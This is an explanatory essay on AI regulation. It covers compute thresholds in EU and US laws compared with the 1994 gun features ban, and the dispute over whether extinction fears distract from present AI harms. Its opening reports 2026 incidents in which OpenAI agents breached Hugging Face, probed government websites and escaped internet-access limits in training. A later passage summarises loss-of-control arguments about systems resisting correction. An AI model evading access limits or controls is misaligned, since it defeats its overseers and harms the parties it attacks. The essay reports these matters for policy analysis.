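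On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted cyber tests with outside parties and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, rather than to the September incident.

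The September incident suggests that the summer's repairs had not removed the tendency. At the end of that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. OpenAI was responding to the loss of control itself, which it had seen in those tests, rather than to another company's complaint.

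Officials paid attention too, though with less effect. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures address how companies supervise their systems, which is closer to the underlying risk than a rule about any one breach would be. But the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

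Polls on data centres show little sign that the breach changed what the public was angry about. Opposition in Heatmap's series rose less from May to August than in the three months before, and negative views of AI came up about as often in the University of Massachusetts poll in September as in Gallup's in April. But those last two polls asked different groups different questions, and both asked about data centres, so both might have missed a new fear of runaway agents. Detecting that fear would take a survey, run before and after July, that asked people to say in their own words what worries them about AI.

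The companies' pauses and the accord show that people who build or oversee AI did pay attention to the loss of control. Most other people had less to draw their attention to it. The agents' messages didn't make funny or frightening screenshots, and the victim was a company that few people outside the industry use. Ordinary people also had no obvious place to complain. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees about the risks of AI, but it can't tell OpenAI how to train its agents.

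## Laws that regulate AI by size, spending and other markers

The European Union and California, unlike a city council, can set rules for the companies that train AI. Both decide which models their laws cover mainly by how much computation went into training them. Although hardly anyone fears computation itself, legislators chose this measure because a company can calculate it before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

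### Why rules use markers

If a law simply forbade companies to release dangerous AI, somebody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, perhaps only after it had done harm. Similarly, if drivers owed only "reasonable care", a judge or jury would have to decide after each crash what speed had been reasonable, as FindLaw explains. A speed limit is a marker, an easily checked stand-in for something harder to prove, and a police officer can enforce it by measuring a car's speed with a radar gun.

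*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) compares the costs of vague standards and precise rules. Precise rules make trials cheaper and let people know beforehand what they may do. But nobody can foresee every circumstance, so precise rules also forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy diners. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out dogs that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about noisy customers. A waiter who admits every well-behaved dog is no longer applying a rule about dogs, so the restaurant can't have the convenience of the rule without some of its mistakes.

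Suppose companies release 1,000 AI models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a thorough safety test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. A regulator who tests only the models above a certain size might have these options:

| Where the line is | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 19 | 181 | 1 |
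| Middle | 50 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moving the line from high to low finds nine more dangerous models and costs another $180 million. The effect of a line also depends on what happens to the models that cross it. At the middle line, testing the 35 harmless models that cross costs $35 million, while banning them deprives the public of 35 useful models. The five dangerous models below the line go untested in both cases.

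### Bayonet mounts and magazines

In January 1989 a man fired a civilian version of the AK-47 rifle into a schoolyard in Stockton, California, killing five children and wounding 29 people. In 1994, after this and other mass shootings, Congress banned "assault weapons" for ten years. The banned guns were semiautomatic, firing one bullet for each pull of the trigger, but so were many guns Congress wanted to leave legal. It therefore banned 18 models by name, along with any other semiautomatic that had at least two features from a list. For rifles that took detachable magazines, the list was a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a grenade launcher, and a flash hider or a barrel threaded to take one.

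Most of these features had little to do with how the guns worked, according to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the Justice Department's research institute. Manufacturers removed some of them and kept selling the guns. Colt sold a version of the banned AR-15 without a flash hider or bayonet mount, which was legal because the pistol grip was its only listed feature. Intratec took the threaded barrel and barrel shroud off its TEC-9 pistol and called the result the AB-10, for "after ban". The Violence Policy Center, which wanted a stricter law, estimated in *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004) that companies had made more than a million such guns. The ban's opponents also called the listed features largely cosmetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic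 Assault Weapons Ban*.

Supporters of the ban argued that a pistol grip or barrel shroud helps a shooter control a gun while firing quickly. Nobody made that argument for the bayonet mount, which was almost purely symbolic. Koper and colleagues report that an earlier draft also banned "substantial substitutes" for the named guns and that its sponsors dropped this provision to win votes, so the law's gaps were not simply due to carelessness.

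The same law banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. A magazine's size determines how many shots someone can fire without reloading, whatever the gun looks like. Before the ban, offenders used assault weapons in about 2 percent of gun crimes by most estimates, and guns with large magazines in 14 to 26 percent. If the underlying risk was people being shot, the magazine limit addressed it much more directly than the features list did.

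After 1994 the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17 and 72 percent in the six cities that Koper and colleagues studied. But even a 72 percent fall from a starting point of 2 percent affects fewer than 1.5 percent of gun crimes, and many of those offenders probably used another gun instead. The use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. Congress had exempted the roughly 25 million large magazines that already existed, and importers brought in 4.7 million more between 1995 and 2000. The limit on large magazines, which was the more useful part of the law, had therefore hardly begun to work when the ban expired in September 2004.

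Even a well-enforced magazine limit might not have saved many people. In one city, 3 percent of handgun attacks with gunfire involved more than ten shots, and those attacks accounted for almost 5 percent of the gunshot victims. Koper and colleagues expected the effects of a renewed ban to be "small at best", although they thought it was too early for a firm verdict.

### Counting the calculations

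AI laws face a similar difficulty, because a dangerous model and a harmless one can look alike from outside. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute as their marker. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 such chips.

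Anyone can make a rough estimate if a company has published a model's size and the amount of text it trained on:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

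In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That implies training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. That December the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tasks. If those tests are a fair guide, V3 is the stronger model even though it falls below the threshold.

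The result also depends on which parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion would put V3 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, but most of those operations never took place. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the rules did not specify how to treat mixtures of experts. A company close to the threshold could exploit such a gap.

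Newer models have moved away from the EU threshold on both sides. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, used 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than for DeepSeek-V3. In the same month xAI released Grok 4. The research institute Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold. Estimates for the largest models are uncertain because developers rarely publish the figures.

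*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A threshold that once covered only a few of the most advanced models would then cover many ordinary ones, while efficient models could still fall below it.

### Where the laws draw their lines

| Law | Status | Which models or companies | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
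| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties for these models from August 2025 | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| US executive order 14110 | President Biden issued it in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests |
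| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
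| New York RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027 | Models above 10^26 operations, from companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish safety plans, report incidents |

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A company can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore still be covered, but only if the Commission designated it.

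The American order's lower threshold for biological models had the same weakness as the features list for guns. It applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. She also noted that one biological model had already exceeded the threshold sixfold without seeming much riskier than earlier ones.

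SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The spending test might have been the stricter of the two. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at optimistic prices. At that rate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered a model just over the compute threshold.

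The gap would also have widened. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the effective threshold would have risen to 2.9 × 10^26 operations by late 2026. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that this requirement halves about every eight months for language models, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years. The spending test kept the bill from covering small companies, but it would have exempted increasingly capable models.

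SB 53 replaced the spending test with one based on revenue, and New York later made the same change to the RAISE Act. Revenue is easy to audit and roughly indicates which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a less reliable sign of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company would have to publish basic information and report incidents if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but California would not require it to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

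SB 53 also uses markers to decide which incidents companies must report. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 worried people in the industry more than any offensive chatbot reply, but it had no known casualties and no known damage on that scale. It would probably count as a critical incident only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so the law could miss the breach even though it covers OpenAI.

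### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

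Those criteria are markers too, and they would miss some of the hazards SB 1047 addressed. A general chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon without operating in a high-risk setting or handling sensitive data. But the criteria fit other harms much better, such as discrimination by a small program that screens job applicants. Heim and Koessler agree that rules against such harms should depend on how people use AI, and that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

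Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to the threshold can't fully explain the veto. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. A poorly chosen threshold does less harm when crossing it leads to disclosure than when it can block a release. Several large AI companies had also lobbied against SB 1047. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed.

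### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Hooker called existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations instead of another number. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but those problems appear in models far below either threshold. Two models with the same training compute also count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

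Hooker's main argument is that small models are improving quickly. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 to 77 percent. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The two models were closer in training compute than in parameters, because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B therefore used roughly a fifth as much training compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. The example still shows that more computation doesn't guarantee a better model.

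Heim and Koessler accept much of this. In their account, training compute correlates with a model's prediction errors, the errors with its abilities, and its abilities with risk. None of these links is perfect. If each correlation were 0.8 in strength and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the whole chain.

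Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a crude measure but good enough for a first filter. A model above the threshold should get closer attention, including tests of what it can do, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test, and so can protect the model from theft during training. Cloud companies can also check the figure without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker gave too little attention to this limited role, and that both the EU law and the American order mostly kept to it.

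That is a good answer to the charge of over-inclusion, since a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, as in the example of the 1,000 models, only requires a test and some paperwork. It is a much weaker answer to under-inclusion, because models below the threshold are never selected for closer tests. The defence depends on whether dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they probably will, since the most advanced language models have consistently been those that used the most training compute. If so, the large models will give regulators a warning before small ones catch up, but regulators would still need to act on it before efficient copies spread.

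Hooker instead proposes a threshold reset each year at a percentile of the models released, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile would keep up with the industry automatically, but it would cover the same share of models however dangerous they were. If companies released 200 models, a rule covering the top 5 percent would apply to ten, whether none or 50 were dangerous. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would be in the top 5 percent. The index would help regulators take danger into account, but they could complete it only once the model existed.

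Both sides had some stake in the argument. Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, which sells AI models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policy makers. Heim had co-written *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommended compute as "a good lever" for regulating the most advanced AI. The paper also warned that progress in chips and software would weaken many such measures over time.

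### Computation after training

The exchange took place just before companies changed how they improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Such models do better with more computation at the time of use, called inference, and this computation does not count as training compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that can reason at length or try many answers. These figures are hypothetical. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that extra computation stops helping after a point, so a model as old as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much.

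How much this matters depends on the harm. Expensive inference would hold back someone who wants to run a million hacking agents, because they have to pay for each one. But a person who needs only a single excellent answer, such as the design of a dangerous virus, may be able to afford a great deal of computation for it.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main training run, because later training usually added about 1 percent more computation. Reasoning models also weaken that recommendation, because companies train them partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems. When xAI launched Grok 4, it indicated that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, which now looks like the better choice.

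Regulators could try to count inference as well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track customers who use very large amounts of it. The companies would then have to learn something about what those customers were doing, which is more intrusive than detecting a large training run. The threshold would also depend on each customer's use, so the same model could be below it for one customer and above it for another.

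Lawmakers could also regulate companies rather than individual models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. A company can train a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold, but it can't easily hide a budget of billions. Such a rule could also cover how a company tests its agents and guards its models, which would have been more relevant to the Hugging Face breach than the size of any one model. But it would miss a small company with an efficient method. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments or staff.

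### Experts' markers and angry markers

The list of gun features came from public alarm about frightening guns, while specialists proposed compute thresholds when most voters had never heard of a FLOP. But specialists can also settle on whatever is easiest to measure, much as people judge a visible feature instead of a hazard. Heim and Koessler openly call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The choice of threshold was also partly political. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was low enough to include leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4, while the American threshold of 10^26 probably covered no model that existed when Biden signed the order.

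The features list and the compute threshold fail differently because they are connected to the hazard in different ways. A gunmaker could remove a bayonet mount without making the rifle less useful to its buyers, but an AI company that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a less capable model. If highly capable AI is the underlying risk, as some people believe, limiting compute can therefore reduce it, though less effectively over time. The features list began to fail as soon as manufacturers redesigned their guns, whereas a compute threshold fails gradually as methods improve, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

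Public anger doesn't always produce a poor marker. Congress put the magazine limit in the same law as the features list, in response to many of the same shootings. A marker's value depends on whether it affects how the harm happens. If the underlying risk is highly capable AI, a limit on the size of new data centres would be a better marker than a list of forbidden chatbot insults, even though both would come more from public anger than from specialists.

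One practical advantage of a marker that came from public anger is that people notice when it stops working. Gun-control groups named the manufacturers that were evading the 1994 law, and voters can see whether a company has built a data centre they rejected. Hardly any voter would notice if 10^26 operations no longer separated the most capable models from the rest, so officials have to keep that figure up to date. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them.

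## The dispute over which AI risk is the distraction

Some critics of compute thresholds object more to the fear behind them than to the number. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that talk of AI destroying humanity hides the harm AI companies already do, and that expensive rules inspired by such talk may shield the largest companies from smaller rivals. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI make the opposite complaint, that arguments about AI's water use and offensive chatbots hide the greater danger.

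### Two accusations

Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and LaCroix, a philosopher, begin with the word "AI". People use it for small programs that help read medical scans, for chatbots, for the data centres that run them and for imagined superintelligent machines. Luccioni and LaCroix think that talking about all of these as one increasingly independent agent makes it easy to forget that particular people decide what to build and where. Conflicts over electricity, surveillance, exploited workers and data taken without permission then turn into engineering problems about controlling a machine, and only the industry's own experts seem qualified to solve them.

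They apply this to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which others saw rogue agents. They see a company that failed to secure its systems and should answer for it under ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a simpler version of the complaint to *El País* in 2024. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as saying that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

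Swoboda and colleagues also explain why people fear losing control of AI. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do, so it may end up with a goal its makers did not intend. Whatever that goal is, staying switched on and gaining resources would help the system reach it, so a capable system might resist correction. If it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion, people might never regain control. In a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adds that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but would get no second chance after a mistake with such a system.

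If this reasoning is right, the main danger would remain even if data centres recycled all their water and chatbots never insulted anyone. Scott Alexander made this point about offensive replies when he predicted that OpenAI would solve its publicity problem without learning to control its models. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most of the physical problems of data centres have solutions, while those who fear loss of control see no solution to it yet.

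This side's best argument is the size of the possible loss. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected 400 million deaths, and even a chance of one in 1,000 is an expected eight million. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The title of a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the argument that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. But the probability is a guess that can't be checked against past cases, so the expected death tolls are no more reliable.

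"Proxy" and "distraction" are different accusations, though people often make them together. Critics who call AI's water use a proxy for loss of control mean that people who complain about water are really worried about control, while critics who call it a distraction mean that the complaints leave less attention for loss of control, whatever the motive behind them. A resident whose well is running low is worried about water itself, but her campaign could still take up committee time that might have gone to loss of control.

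### The distraction argument

The distraction argument has the same form whichever risk it defends:

1. Attention is limited.
2. A campaign about one AI risk takes attention from another.
3. The neglected risk matters more.
4. Therefore the campaign does harm.

Swoboda and colleagues use newspapers and blogs to reconstruct a longer version of the distraction argument, one directed only at talk of extinction, and find it largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk. Someone who fears extinction could use the same four steps against a campaign about AI's water use.

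Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a campaign about AI catastrophe attracts 100 hours of public attention, of which 20 would otherwise have gone to AI surveillance and 80 to football. If an hour spent on surveillance does three times as much good as an hour spent on catastrophe, the campaign gains 100 units of good and loses 60. It would do harm overall only if an hour on surveillance did more than five times as much good. The argument therefore requires an estimate of how much attention moves from one risk to the other, not just evidence that some does.

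Luccioni and LaCroix would not accept that the 100 hours do any good, because they think talk of catastrophe helps AI companies. If they are right, the campaign does harm even if it distracts nobody.

### What frightening headlines did to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

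| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
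| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck.

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but only one result suggests that they distracted people from present harms. In the May study, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower. In the June study, readers' ratings were slightly higher. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in June implies a margin of error from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's. However, the June study had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a different reaction in Britain.

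The ratings also let people give extinction a higher score without giving present harms a lower one, whereas an editor who puts one story at the top of the front page has to move another. The February and May studies also used rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's main test uses the ratings. It also measures a reaction to five headlines rather than to years of coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer sympathetic to existential concerns, goes beyond the evidence when it cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

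There is also some evidence that messages about extinction raise less concern about AI than messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found this difference when it tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to take more interest in AI policy, so they were looking for messages that would have that effect. A campaigner who fears extinction could use their finding to recruit people through worries about jobs. That would bring more attention to a present harm, but it would also deliberately make that harm a proxy for extinction risk.

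### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, reported an example from Argentina. Farmers planned a season's crops and rated their concern about politics, climate and prices, then did both again after seeing a seasonal climate forecast. Their concern about climate rose and their concern about politics fell. But every farmer saw a forecast, so the ratings might have changed simply because the farmers repeated the exercise.

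The pandemic provided a much larger test, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly while older ones stayed the same. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33 percent thought the reverse.

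Attention to climate, however, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5 percent of the total in those months, so their addition alone would barely have lowered the share. People were tweeting about climate less relative to other topics.

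Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found the same split in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. In an earlier poster on the research, Sisco (2020) went further and wrote that "worry begets worry".

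Not every study agrees. Evensen and colleagues cite research finding that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed. Evensen and colleagues also asked how serious climate change was, which is not quite the same as asking how much it worried people. School strikes and wildfires between their two surveys may have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it.

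Worry may also decline some time after attention does. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues directed people's attention to an environmental risk. Even a moment's attention made the risk seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If that effect works in reverse over months, a risk that drops out of the news will eventually worry people less. Evensen and colleagues' second survey was probably too early to detect this.

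This may not all apply to AI, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, while surveillance and loss of control both belong to "AI". If an editor allows only one AI story a day, the two risks compete directly for space. But a story about runaway agents may also lead readers to coverage of surveillance that they would not otherwise have read.

### Summits, laws and front pages

Space on front pages and legislative agendas is more strictly limited than people's capacity to worry, so some crowding out is unavoidable. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, which left less time for bias and labour. Swoboda and colleagues defend the emphasis by comparing the summit to a climate summit, which rightly concentrates on warming and leaves habitat loss to other meetings. This defence holds only if meetings on other AI risks take place and have similar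 influence.

Swoboda and colleagues collect evidence suggesting that, over a longer period, governments did not neglect present harms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the largest models. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Google searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without that talk, and legislatures might have passed more laws on present harms.

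Events in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that fear of extinction paralyses action on material harm. Warnings of catastrophe were widespread, yet Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the midterm elections, and hundreds of local governments had restricted data centres. The two concerns may have grown together because each reinforced the other, or because AI became more prominent and raised both.

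*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the claim that one AI risk distracts individuals from another, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Funding could work differently from both worry and news space. A donor who cares only about extinction would probably not have paid for research on biased hiring software, so a grant from that donor takes no money away from such research. But a government research agency with one budget for AI safety has to choose how much to spend on each.

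Some remedies do compete for engineers' time. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction. Stronger security for AI models, by contrast, could help with both concerns.

### Who decides which risk is real

The third premise is that the neglected risk matters more, and people were disputing who gets to decide that long before the dispute over AI. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no society can worry about every danger, and that each picks out the ones that fit its way of life and its ideas about blame. One of their examples was the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, who suffered from many deadly diseases but worried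 mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. Douglas and Wildavsky explained American alarm about pollution similarly, arguing that egalitarian groups held their members together by warning of dangers from big business and government.

This cultural theory of risk suggests why one person sees AI as a problem of corporate power and another sees it as a problem of technical control, but it cannot show that either is wrong. Douglas later stressed that the dangers people select are real, and that her theory was about how people select them.

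Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of availability cascades with Timur Kuran, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. He wanted specialists, using cost-benefit analysis and partly insulated from public alarm, to have a large role in deciding which risks to regulate. If the public panics about a harmless pesticide, for example, officials should be able to spend money on reducing a deadlier risk instead.

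Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that values and factual beliefs are too closely connected for officials to respect one while correcting the other. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, they found that cultural values predicted how dangerous people thought pollution or guns were. People who distrusted commerce and inequality saw more danger in industry than people who prized individual freedom and respect for authority. Kahan and colleagues concluded that a judgement about risk partly expresses a view of what a good society looks like. An expert who overrules it as a mistake may therefore be imposing a different view. Brian Wynne had made much the same objection to how officials handled doubts about GM crops.

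Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that people often adopt the beliefs of those around them because they cannot check the facts themselves. If so, a belief that matches someone's values can still be false and get people killed. His argument is reasonable for pesticides, where scientists can at least count tumours in rats, but it is harder to apply to AI because the specialists disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI researchers, give estimates of the danger so far apart that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one camp of experts must be fundamentally wrong. Before handing the decision to experts, somebody would have to choose between computer scientists, economists and labour lawyers, and that choice would largely determine the answer.

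Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where AI optimists and pessimists diverge. On extinction and jobs, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more when the subject was AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute evidence that a chatbot companion makes people less lonely, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters.

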